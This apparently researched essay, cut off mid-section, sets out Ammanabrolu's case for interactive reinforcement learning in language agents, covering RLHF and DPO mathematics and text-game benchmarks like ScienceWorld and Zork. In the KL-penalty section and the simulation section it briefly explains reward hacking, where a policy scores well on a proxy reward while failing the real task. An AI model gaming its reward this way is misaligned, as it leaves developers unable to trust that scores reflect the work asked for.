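# Prithviraj Ammanabrolu's case for interactive reinforcement learning in aligning language agents

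## Who Ammanabrolu is and how language models are trained

Prithviraj (Raj) Ammanabrolu is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California San Diego. He works on language agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions, receive the results and work towards a goal. Throughout his talks, lectures and papers, he argues that a model trained only on text lacks much of what an agent needs, and that it should then learn from the results of its own actions and from people's feedback on them. He uses reinforcement learning (RL) for this, in which a model tries actions and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

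Ammanabrolu's argument is spread across talk abstracts, lecture slides and papers with many co-authors, and no single essay lays it out. The slides are often just a few phrases around a diagram, and what Ammanabrolu said aloud to connect them is mostly missing, so any orderly version of the argument is partly a reconstruction.

### From text adventures to human feedback

Ammanabrolu took his doctorate at Georgia Tech under Mark Riedl, studying text-adventure games, which describe a scene in words and wait for the player to type a command. In an early workshop talk, *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he presented an agent that built a graph of facts about the game world as it explored and used the graph to rule out pointless commands. He defended his thesis on 14 July 2021 before a committee that included researchers from Microsoft and Facebook,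 according to Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Prithviraj Ammanabrolu* (2021). He had spent time at both companies' research labs as a student, according to Underline's *Prithviraj Ammanabrolu*.

He then joined the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, on a team called Mosaic. He next worked at MosaicML, an unrelated start-up that Databricks bought in 2023. UC San Diego's *AI Researcher Raj Ammanabrolu Joins CSE to Collaborate with Academia, Industry* (2024) describes him as the part-time leader of that company's effort to scale up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and RL then tunes the first model to score well with the second.

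He joined the San Diego faculty in 2024 and runs the PEARLS lab (Pragmatically Exploring Agents with Reinforced Languages) there. The lab aims to build agents that learn both from people who tell them how to improve, as in RLHF, and from environments where they can observe the effects of their actions, as in a game, which combines the two halves of his career.

In October 2026 the university launched a Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence, which will study the alignment, oversight and evaluation of AI agents. Fox's announcement, *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*, names six co-leads for the center's first two initiatives. Ammanabrolu is not one of them, though he could have a smaller role in the center.

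### The talks and lectures

As a final-year doctoral student, Ammanabrolu gave a talk titled *Language Learning in Interactive Environments* to NLP with Friends, an online seminar series. In the talk's tagline, he asked why a machine should learn to talk by reading other people's talk: "why not just try talking?" In the abstract, he named interactivity and grounding as two components of human language learning that he wanted machines to have. Grounding means tying words to the states, objects and consequences of an environment.

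Three years later the programme also included human preferences. Ammanabrolu (2024), in *Interactive and Grounded Language Learning*, a Stanford seminar on 7 November, proposed agents that gather human preferences through feedback, which shapes "how" they carry out a task. The agents also learn world models, which they use to decide "what" to do in the current situation and "why", given how the environment behaves. Ammanabrolu (2025), in *Interactive and Grounded Learning*, used almost the same abstract at Cambridge on 5 June, with a biography that still listed Databricks. Both abstracts open with a sentence from his 2021 thesis abstract about natural language as a defining mark of human intelligence, but neither the thesis abstract nor the student talk mentions human preferences. RLHF became the industry's standard method in the years between, and it looks as if Ammanabrolu fitted it into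 a research programme he had begun with games.

The best source for the details of training is Ammanabrolu's lecture deck, *RL for Language (Agents)*, which is undated but discusses Llama 3, released by Meta in April 2024. His lab has since taught RL for language agents twice more, on 12 and 17 February in the winter schedule from PEARLS Lab (2026) and on 7 and 12 May in the spring schedule from PEARLS Lab (2026). Students in the course begin with a documentary about text adventures, then build simulations, then study planning and classical RL. They reach language models only in the sixth week, whereas most courses on language models would start with them.

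### How training works

Throughout, the slides use the example of a model meant to continue any movie review positively, however negative its opening. The review in the example begins "I loved the book but really hated the movie".

As Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens so far, and it writes a passage by repeating this step. The first stage of training, pre-training, adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts an enormous body of existing text well. Ammanabrolu gives this stage one slide, on which an imagined listener objects that he forgot pre-training and asks what it does. The answer is "Weight initialization." Though this is a joke, it reflects his position that the most expensive stage of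 building a model is preparation for training an agent.

A pre-trained model will continue the review in any plausible way, including "Awful, awful, awful". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called behaviour cloning, narrows the range of continuations by training the model to imitate good ones written by experts, using the same next-token prediction. Ammanabrolu estimates that expert writing costs about $200 per turn (one exchange with the model), or roughly $2 million for 10,000 turns.

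Next the model writes several continuations and people mark which they prefer. For example, they prefer one that begins "At first anyway, but I warmed slowly as I watched" to "Awful, awful, awful". Ammanabrolu estimates that this feedback costs $20 per turn, a tenth of the price of a demonstration, and concludes that learning from feedback scales much better than SFT. The slides give no source for these prices, and they compare cost per turn rather than how much the model learns per turn. A demonstration contains an entire good answer, while a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Even at the lower price, he puts Llama 2's bill at more than $25 million for 1.4 million samples, and the bills for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 at around $100 million each.

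Nobody can afford to ask a person about every output during training, so engineers fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Ammanabrolu calls it a proxy for human judgment and notes only that it learns from some variant of a ranking loss. The usual variant rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

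$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r(A) is the reward of reply A, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If the two replies have equal rewards, the formula predicts that people will split evenly between them. It predicts that 73% will choose A if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if A's reward is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reply's reward changes nothing. The rewards therefore rank replies against one another but don't set a level at which a reply counts as good.

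In the last stage, RL trains the model, now called the policy because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards the replies that scored well. The standard objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced:

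$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is a reply, π is the policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_start(y|x) over replies that the policy writes. If the policy has become eight times as likely as the starting model to write a reply, the logarithm for that reply is log 8, or about 2.1, and the penalty lowers its reward by 2.1β. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on human judgements of replies roughly like those the starting model writes. Its scores may be meaningless on stranger text, and without a penalty the policy can drift towards strange text that scores well. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward while failing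 the task that the reward was meant to measure.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what β does. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model is evenly split between two replies, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. With β = 10 the better reply's share rises only to about 52%. With β = 1 it rises to 73%, and with β = 0.1 to over 99.99%. (Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, a rival method, uses this solution to do without a separate reward model.)

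In mathematics and programming, software can often supply the reward instead of people by checking the answer. Developers call this RL with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 rely heavily on this method but still use large amounts of RLHF.

### Writing as a series of actions

RL was developed around games and robots, where the actions are obvious. Ammanabrolu applies it to text by describing writing as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making one choice after another. The state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token from the vocabulary. The transition appends that token to the text. For example, if the state is "I loved the book but hated the movie." and the action is "However", the next state is the same text with "However" added.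 A reward function scores the result, a discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, and K is the maximum length. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

Transitions in this process are deterministic, since choosing a token simply appends it to the text. The difficulty is the number of choices. Ammanabrolu asks his students to imagine a controller with about 100,000 buttons. By comparison, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 250 in Go. Over twenty moves or tokens, that makes around 10³¹ possible sequences in chess, 10⁴⁸ in Go and 10¹⁰⁰ in text. No policy could search that space from scratch. RL on language works because pre-training and SFT have already concentrated the probability on a tiny, sensible part of it. Calling these stages "weight initialization" understates their contribution. If the starting model would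 almost never write a good answer, the policy won't produce one during training, and there will be none to reward. Ammanabrolu makes the related point that people can give useful feedback only if the first model's outputs are already reasonable.

Rewards usually arrive late. In the common set-up the reward model scores the finished reply, and every token before the last gets zero. One can then treat the whole reply as a single action, and the slides point out that this is equivalent to the token-by-token version when γ = 1. The reason is short. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and training on either version pushes every token by the same final score:

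$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x,y)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

J is the expected reward, and ∇J is the direction to move the weights to increase it. The method, called REINFORCE, gives estimates of this direction that are correct on average but very noisy. A reply with one good clause and one bad one gets a single score, which is applied to every token. Ammanabrolu says that almost all RL on language before about 2018 worked this way, and that finer-grained versions do much better.

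One remedy is to train a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect from a given state. Training then replaces the raw score with the advantage, which is how much better a token turned out than the average choice at that point. If the policy was already likely to write a warm review, a warm ending has little advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, combines a critic with a limit on how far the policy may move in one update. But as Ammanabrolu acknowledges in his slides, it is hard for a critic to judge the value of half a sentence.

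### Three premises

Ammanabrolu's case for training agents this way has three premises. Their wording and numbering are a reconstruction, and his own statements support some premises more directly than others.

1. Static text does not teach an agent enough about acting.
2. Feedback on a model's own fresh attempts corrects it better than fixed data does.
3. Rewards can carry what people want well enough to align an agent.

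The premise about static text has the clearest source. In *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021) hypothesize that interactivity and grounding are key to making agents that use language in pursuit of a goal, as they are to human language learning. This means that text is insufficient, but it can still be useful, and Ammanabrolu's own pipeline begins with a great deal of it. The comparison with people is suggestive at best, because a language model reads vastly more than any child hears and may get from text some of what children get from interaction.

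The main evidence for the premise about fresh attempts is a slide that calls RL "personalized learning" because it teaches the model to fix "its specific mistakes". The reasoning, which is easy to fill in, is that demonstrations show what an expert would do, whether or not the model already does it, and contain no examples of blunders an expert would never make. When the model generates its own replies, those blunders turn up and get low scores. The slides' price comparison doesn't support this premise. It favours comparisons over demonstrations, but a fixed set of comparisons, collected once and reused, is just as cheap per turn as a fresh one.

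Ammanabrolu's own words on rewards are scarcer than on his other topics. His slide mentions a proxy for human judgment, but he does not specify there whether it is a good or bad one. The closest thing to a direct statement is a second-hand report in Tur (2025), *Remarks from IVADO's First Workshop on Improving the Capabilities and Safety*, a student's write-up of a Montreal meeting in October 2025. Tur reports that Ammanabrolu suggested rewards, environments and a model's prior knowledge are "levers" that can reconcile safety with capability. In Tur's summary, fine-grained feedback and lightweight reward models can align a model without exhaustive supervision.

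The premise about fresh attempts depends on that one. RL on a model's own outputs efficiently strengthens whatever the reward favors and removes whatever it penalizes. If the reward is wrong, RL is just as efficient at training behavior that the people who chose the reward didn't want.

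## The case for learning language by acting in an environment

The oldest part of Ammanabrolu's argument is the premise that static text does not teach an agent enough about acting. The slogan of his student talk, "why not just try talking?", covers interactivity, which means acting and getting a response, but not grounding, the tie between words and an environment. An agent can have either one without the other. In RLHF, a model interacts by writing a reply and receiving a score, but its reply changes nothing in any world. A transcript of an expert playing a text adventure is grounded because every command comes with a room and a result, but a model that reads it did not choose the commands and gets no results for the ones the expert didn't try.

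PEARLS Lab's *Teach agents to operate in complex text-based simulations* recommends text games as the "environments of choice" for training language agents, because a player perceives the world, acts on it and talks to its characters entirely through language.

In the student abstract, Ammanabrolu wrote that "what" people say or do depends on the situation, and that "why" they do it draws on common sense gained through experience. In his later talks, he assigned both to the world model, a representation of the environment that lets the agent predict what its actions will do, and assigned "how" to human feedback. If someone asks an agent to boil water, it can use the world model to work out that it should put a pot on the stove, because stoves heat what stands on them, and learn from feedback that the owner would rather it used the old pot. An earlier talk, *Modeling Worlds in Text*, described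 such a model as a graph of facts that the agent builds out of curiosity, with a separate reward for finding new information. The two roles overlap, since people also have preferences about what an agent does, not only how it does it. He took up this problem with a text-game agent called GALAD.

### One turn of Zork

In *Simulated Environments and Reality*, a lecture from his 2026 course, Ammanabrolu builds a simulation out of states, actions and a transition rule. A state is the set of statements that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which are true afterwards.

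One of his examples is Zork, a treasure hunt game from 1977 that opens in a field beside a white house and a small mailbox. In the opening state, the player is west of the house and the mailbox is closed, with a leaflet inside. The action "open mailbox" requires the player to be near the mailbox. The transition changes the mailbox from closed to open, and the game prints that opening it reveals a leaflet. The reward is zero because a leaflet isn't a treasure.

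When a language model writes ordinary text, each step only adds the model's own token to the text, but in Zork the next observation contains something the player didn't write and couldn't see beforehand. The player never sees the whole state, so it has to explore and remember. Rewards are also sparse. A perfect game takes 228 moves and earns 350 points, according to Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, and most of those moves earn nothing.

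Ammanabrolu says in the lecture that a simulation, such as one of these games, is to RL what a dataset is to supervised learning. His reason is that we can often recognise success without knowing the best way to reach it. There are many ways to do the laundry, with different loads, machines and detergents, and nobody knows the best one in advance, but anyone can tell when the laundry is done. A simulation lets an agent try many ways and compare them, whereas a dataset of demonstrations records the ones the demonstrators used. Trying them in the real world would wear out robots and endanger people. A simulation doesn't need a reward (he gives the video game *Goat Simulator* as an example), but a useful one usually gives at least a point for reaching the goal.

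The argument works only if the agent sometimes reaches the goal. In ScienceWorld, a text game that Ammanabrolu helped design, a player has about 200,000 combinations of actions and objects at each step, and the shortest solution to the boiling task takes about 100 steps. An agent exploring at random would practically never earn the reward for finishing. The designers therefore added rewards for subgoals, such as turning on the stove. But writing those subgoals requires already knowing much of the solution, and exploration was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

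### ScienceWorld and the success of imitation

ScienceWorld was also the most direct test of the premise. In *ScienceWorld*, Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) asked whether models that could answer school science questions could also carry out the experiments. Their simulated world has ten locations, up to 200 types of object, and simple models of heat, electricity, chemistry and genetics. Its 30 tasks include melting a substance, testing whether a fork conducts electricity and growing fruit. The tasks have 7,200 variations, which change the objects and starting places. The researchers also kept some substances, animals and plants out of the training set so that agents would first encounter them in testing.

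One agent, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), had 1.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It learned by RL in eight parallel copies of the game, for 100,000 steps in each. Two other agents had 11 billion parameters each. They started from a model that answered science questions, then learned to imitate solutions from hand-coded expert programs. One of them, the cloning agent, had 211,092 examples of what the expert did next. On a scale from 0 to 1, DRRN averaged 0.17 and the two larger agents averaged 0.08 each. Wang and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that agents need grounding in interactive environments.

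This comparison is weak support for learning by interaction. All the agents were bad at the tasks. The DRRN scored 0.03 on boiling, and on finding a non-living thing it scored 0.56, worse than an agent that picked valid commands at random (0.63). The large models had trained on demonstrations from ScienceWorld itself, not just on text about science, so they had grounding but lacked interaction. The agents also produced commands differently. The DRRN chose from a list of valid commands that the simulator supplied, whereas the large models wrote their own, which were often invalid, and the researchers ran the highest-ranked one that appeared on the list. Because of these differences, the gap between the agents can't be attributed to interaction alone.

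A year later the gap had almost closed. In *SwiftSage*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023), again including Ammanabrolu, reported scores of 15.56 out of 100 for the DRRN and 14.66 for one of the 11-billion-parameter imitators. They then trained a much smaller imitator, with 770 million parameters, that scored 49.22. It had a record of its last ten actions and their results, a list of the rooms it had visited, and a training set in which common tasks and actions didn't crowd out rare ones. The large imitators of 2022 apparently scored low more because of limited memory and unbalanced data than because of a lack of interaction.

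The small imitator did struggle when something went wrong, as the premise would predict. Its demonstrations contained only the shortest correct solutions, with no examples of recovering from a mistake, so it tended to repeat useless actions when faced with a broken stove. Lin and colleagues' full system hands control to GPT-4 after five steps without reward, or when a command is invalid, a critical decision comes up, or something unexpected happens. GPT-4 reviews what has gone wrong and plans the next few actions. This raised the average score to 84.68. The system depends on feedback from the environment during play, but nobody trained either part by RL in ScienceWorld.

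Imitation won even more clearly in four simpler games about navigation, arithmetic, sorting and tidying. Wang, Jansen and two colleagues, who also wrote the ScienceWorld paper, found in *Behavior Cloned Transformers are Neurosymbolic Reasoners* (2022, published 2023) that an imitator averaged 0.72 on unseen games and the DRRN 0.20. With tools such as a calculator, the imitator reached 0.99, while the DRRN fell to 0.14. They suspect that the DRRN favored quick rewards. In the arithmetic game, for example, it could pick up the right number of apples by luck before reading the sum, which taught it nothing it could use in the next game. They caution that their imitator needed perfect demonstrations, which many applications don't have.

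That caution limits how much these results count against Ammanabrolu's case. In both papers, someone had already written a program that solved every task, so there was an expert to copy. His laundry argument is about tasks with no such program. But the DRRN's scores are hardly encouraging for those tasks.

### What language models score now

General-purpose language models have since overtaken all the 2022 agents on ScienceWorld. In *TALES*, which Ammanabrolu also co-authored, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran 34 models on 122 text games with a short prompt and at most 100 moves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 82.3% on ScienceWorld without demonstrations from the researchers. On Microsoft's leaderboard for the benchmark, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, reached 93.0%.

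The same models did badly on 54 games written for human players. None reached 15% in the paper, and o3 later scored about 16%. The limit on moves partly explains this, because even a perfect walkthrough collects only 57% of the points in 100 moves. But Cui and colleagues also found that models failed to learn from the games' responses. In one household game, the player can hold only one object, and every failed command gets the same reply, "Nothing happens". Even the best agents didn't work out the rule and kept trying to pick up a second object. Models also got stuck in Zork, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the game by name and the researchers strongly suspected that models had trained on transcripts of it. This is the paper's best evidence for Ammanabrolu's premise, because having read about a game evidently wasn't enough to play it well.

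Later scores depend heavily on how much help a model gets. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from the games of Infocom, the company that sold Zork, and models get much further in it when they have clues to the puzzles. In *zork-bench* (Aiken, April 2026), most models collected only a couple of Zork's treasures in 500 turns, though human newcomers did no better in an hour. The same month, Affine Layer reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had almost finished the game in a single run. It had a manual, a map and a complete walkthrough, so the run tested its ability to follow instructions and recover from mistakes more than its ability to explore.

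An agent can't rely on a memorised walkthrough in a new game. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reported in summer 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had solved a ten-room adventure he had written as a private test. One small game is thin evidence, but ARC-AGI-3, a much larger test, gave a similar result. It puts agents in unfamiliar turn-based games, without text, and leaves them to discover the goals. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state. These notes are very close to the world model Ammanabrolu wanted agents to learn, except that Astra built them during play.

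Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) described an experiment in which models played a complex board game repeatedly and, as of July, showed little sign of learning from experience. The models could practise before being scored, since a run normally consists of ten playthroughs and only the last two count, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. They could also take notes as they played.

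### Is pre-training only "weight initialization"?

These scores suggest that pre-training contributes more than Ammanabrolu implies on the slide that reduces it to "Weight initialization." On ScienceWorld, the best agent of 2022 scored 17% after training inside the game, while o3, a general-purpose model that began with pre-training on text, scored 93%. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different set-ups and ScienceWorld's solutions have been public for years. Still, the gap is large, and the most likely explanation is that pre-training had already taught o3 elementary-school facts, such as that stoves heat water and that metal conducts.

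But the finished models have had more than pre-training. Reasoning models such as o3 go through a lot of RL with verifiable rewards, so their scores don't show what text alone can do. Not every kind of RL is enough, either. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through RL on mathematics and code, scored 15.8% on ScienceWorld, while Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta tuned by imitation and DPO, scored 51.9%. R1 may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to query it twice for every move. If practice matters, models probably have to practice acting in an environment.

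Smaller models provide better evidence for Ammanabrolu. In ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which consists of static puzzles, and 2.55% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% and 2.82%. A model of that size can therefore solve most static puzzles and still do very poorly in an interactive environment. The largest models have closed the gap, but we can't tell from the scores whether this was due to their size or to training in environments. OpenAI also reports leading results for GPT-6 Astra in computer use, browsing and software engineering. Developers can simulate and check many such tasks, so RL on them probably contributed, but outsiders can only guess how much.

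A fairer test of interaction compares SFT and RL on the same model. Chu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using a card game and a navigation task, and then changed the rules. In the card game, players combine four cards to reach a target number, and the researchers changed the values of the jack, queen and king. Models trained with RL coped with new rules and new visual conditions much better than those trained with SFT, which tended to memorise the training rules. This is the result the ScienceWorld researchers were looking for, from a much cleaner comparison. But RL worked only after some SFT, which is training by imitation, had stabilised the format of the model's answers.

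RL's advantage over SFT may come from the data it trains on. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap by filtering the examples used for SFT, and notes that SFT on a stronger model's outputs can sometimes match or beat RL. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit of interaction without training its own model interactively, as long as someone else had already trained the stronger model.

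Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raise a more basic doubt about whether RL teaches models anything new. They compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards, letting each make many attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them.

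For example, suppose the original model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%. In 100 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving the first at least once and a 63% chance of solving the second. If RL raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, the model becomes far more reliable but can now solve only one of the two. Yue and colleagues found that the original models could already produce the reasoning in the RL-trained models' answers, and that training often narrowed the range of reasoning the models could produce. Imitating a stronger model could widen that range.

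*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this finding, arguing that RL can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training follows a curriculum. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, they studied problems in which the model gets no new information between the question and its final answer. By contrast, a player who opens the mailbox learns about a leaflet that they could not have discovered by thinking longer. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest repeated interaction with an environment as one way RL might do better.

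The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the slogan. A capable agent gets most of its knowledge of the world from text, and RL without it made almost no progress in ScienceWorld. Through interaction, the agent learns facts about its particular situation and practices recovering from mistakes, which expert demonstrations tend to leave out. Some of this learning can happen during use without changing the model's weights, as it did with GPT-4 in SwiftSage.

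### From simulation to reality

Training in a simulation is useful only if the skill carries over to where the agent will work. In his 2026 lecture, Ammanabrolu asks whether it does and answers "not really (for now)". He treats this as the general problem of getting a model to handle situations unlike its training data. His rule of thumb is to make the simulation as realistic as possible.

Text games do poorly by that rule. Ammanabrolu sorts simulations by how much reasoning and how much perception they demand, and he rates Zork high on reasoning and low on perception. The real world demands a lot of both, so a robot that has learned to type "open mailbox" still has to find the handle. Still, there is some evidence that skills learned in text games transfer. Wang and colleagues note in the ScienceWorld paper that earlier researchers had paired a text game with a 3D version of the same house,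 and that practice in the text game helped agents in the 3D one.

The gap is smaller for an agent that works on a computer, where much of the environment already consists of text and commands. Someone still has to build the simulation, and Ammanabrolu warns that good ones are very expensive. His "holy grail" is to have a model learn the simulator instead. But an agent trained in a learned simulator would also learn the simulator's errors, and might find ways to succeed that work only there.

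## Online reinforcement learning compared with training on fixed preference data

Expert demonstrations can have gaps, like those that left SwiftSage's small imitation-trained model stuck at a broken stove. Ammanabrolu's remedy is "personalized learning", in which the model learns from its own scored mistakes. A fixed dataset can't adapt this way as the model changes.

Ammanabrolu estimates that a comparison costs a tenth as much as a demonstration, which is a separate argument for feedback. Whether comparisons teach a model more for the same money has to be tested, and he had already worked on a small version of that question in 2022.

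### GRUE and NLPO

In 2022, many language researchers doubted that RL was worth the trouble because it was much less stable than supervised training. Ammanabrolu was joint first author of *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a benchmark called GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation) to test whether it was. The benchmark's seven tasks include continuing a film review positively, summarising news, translating English into German and writing a sentence that uses a given set of words. Each task has automatic scores that can serve as rewards. The models had 117 million or 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

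The researchers suspected that RL was unstable largely because the vocabulary is so big. Their algorithm, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), is PPO with a mask over unlikely tokens. It keeps an older copy of the policy, which it updates at regular intervals. At each token, it finds the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability under the older copy is above a threshold, and sets the policy's probability for all other tokens to zero. For example, if the copy gives "However" 60%, "Eventually" 25%, "At" 10%, and the rest of the vocabulary the last 5%, then with a threshold of 0.9 the policy can choose only among those three words. In his lectures, Ammanabrolu explains that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to natural language in general, while the mask keeps it close to the language of the task.

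The average sentiment score on the film reviews was 0.49 before training, 0.54 after SFT, 0.60 after PPO and 0.61 after NLPO. But RL alone beat SFT on only two of the seven tasks by the automatic measures. RL after SFT beat SFT alone on six, and human raters agreed on three of the five tasks they judged. The abstract's claim that RL is "generally better" than supervised methods therefore holds mainly for RL that starts from a supervised model. Where the pre-trained model was bad at a task, RL alone sometimes taught it to repeat parts of the input.

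Ramamurthy and colleagues also tested the cost argument. They trained a classifier on reviews with sentiment labels, used it as the reward, and compared RL with SFT on positive reviews. RL did better even when SFT had five times as much data, and it still scored 0.60 with a classifier trained on only a tenth of the labels. This is better evidence than the slide's prices because it measures what a model learns from the data. However, the experiment favours RL, since the final test used the same kind of sentiment classifier that had supplied the reward. It also compares feedback only with demonstrations. Training on a fixed set of comparisons is a stronger alternative to online RL, and DPO, the best-known method for doing so, appeared the following year.

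### "DPO is also RL!"

In his February 2026 lectures, Ammanabrolu lists "DPO or RLHF?" among the things he often hears and doesn't want to hear from his students. He answers, "Incorrect question. DPO is also RL!" He classes DPO as offline RL, which learns a policy from a large existing dataset of rewards or preferences, and PPO as online RL, which queries a reward function while the policy is generating. He considers online RL much closer to learning from "realtime" feedback.

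Ammanabrolu credits DPO with being easy to implement and with letting its user recover a reward function from the trained policy. He objects that it does not explore, and so cannot personalize learning, that it can only use comparisons and rankings, and that it easily overfits to a noisy dataset. He says PPO ("or any online RL") can optimise any kind of feedback, and he expects it in theory to perform much better because it explores. The only drawback he lists for PPO is "Many Eng challenges", and he asks for engineering support.

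The restriction to comparisons and rankings comes from DPO's loss, not from offline training in general. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains offline on single replies that people have marked as good or bad. Lack of exploration is the more serious criticism, and its source can be seen in the mathematics of DPO.

### How DPO works

DPO starts from π*, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective:

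$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. As Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, shows, one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies' rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. This leaves a formula for people's choices that contains no reward model, only the policy and the starting model. Training then adjusts the policy π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

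$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

where y_w is the reply people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. The policy never has to write anything during training. But the loss contains only replies that are in the dataset, and it says nothing directly about any others.

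### The reply nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their rewards are 1, 0 and −2, and β = 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives 1.36, 0.40 and 0.014. Dividing these numbers by their sum gives the best policy, about 0.77, 0.23 and 0.01.

Suppose people compared only A with B, and chose A 73% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a reward difference of 1. DPO's loss is lowest when A is about 3.4 times as likely as B. The best policy meets that condition, but a policy that gives A, B and the worst reply with probabilities of 0.386, 0.114 and 0.500 has the same loss. That policy's average reward is −0.61, compared with 0.75 for the best policy and 0.30 for the model before training.

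Online RL wouldn't converge to that policy. Half of the sampled replies would be C. After the KL penalty, C would score about −3.6, while A and B would each score about 1.3, so training would shift probability away from C.

This assumes that the reward model scores C correctly, but a reward model trained on the same comparisons has no data on C either. If it gives C a score of 0, online RL still brings C down to about 5%, because the KL penalty discourages any large rise from the starting 10%. If it gives C a score of 3, online RL raises C to 53%. Sampling produces a reply that is missing from the data, but the policy improves only if the reward for that reply is reasonable.

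DPO is also unlikely to go this wrong in practice. Training begins with C at 0.1, and nothing in the loss pushes it up. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each reply, training would end with A, B and C near 0.71, 0.21 and 0.09. In a real network, replies share parameters, so changing A and B also changes C, in a direction the loss doesn't control. Lambert notes that DPO can lower the probability of both replies in a pair, with the rejected one falling further. Some researchers think the lost probability goes to behaviour the data don't cover, though Lambert says the practical effect isn't well understood.

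### Fresh data or a different loss?

Lambert also disagrees with Ammanabrolu about how to classify DPO and PPO. In *Life after DPO*, a Stanford lecture, Lambert (2024) calls them "very different optimizers", since DPO learns directly from preferences and PPO uses RL's update rules. He adds that the difference is "not really online vs offline RL", though he calls that point more muddled.

Whether DPO counts as RL is mostly a question of terminology, but Lambert's framing helps separate two choices that Ammanabrolu's slide combines: which loss to use and whether to keep generating fresh data. In online DPO, a developer has the current policy write new replies, ranks them with a reward model, and applies DPO's loss to the new pairs.

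*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested the two choices separately on Llama 3.1 8B. It compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. It also varied how often the model generating DPO's training replies received the latest weights: never in offline DPO, after every training step in online DPO, and every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online DPO.

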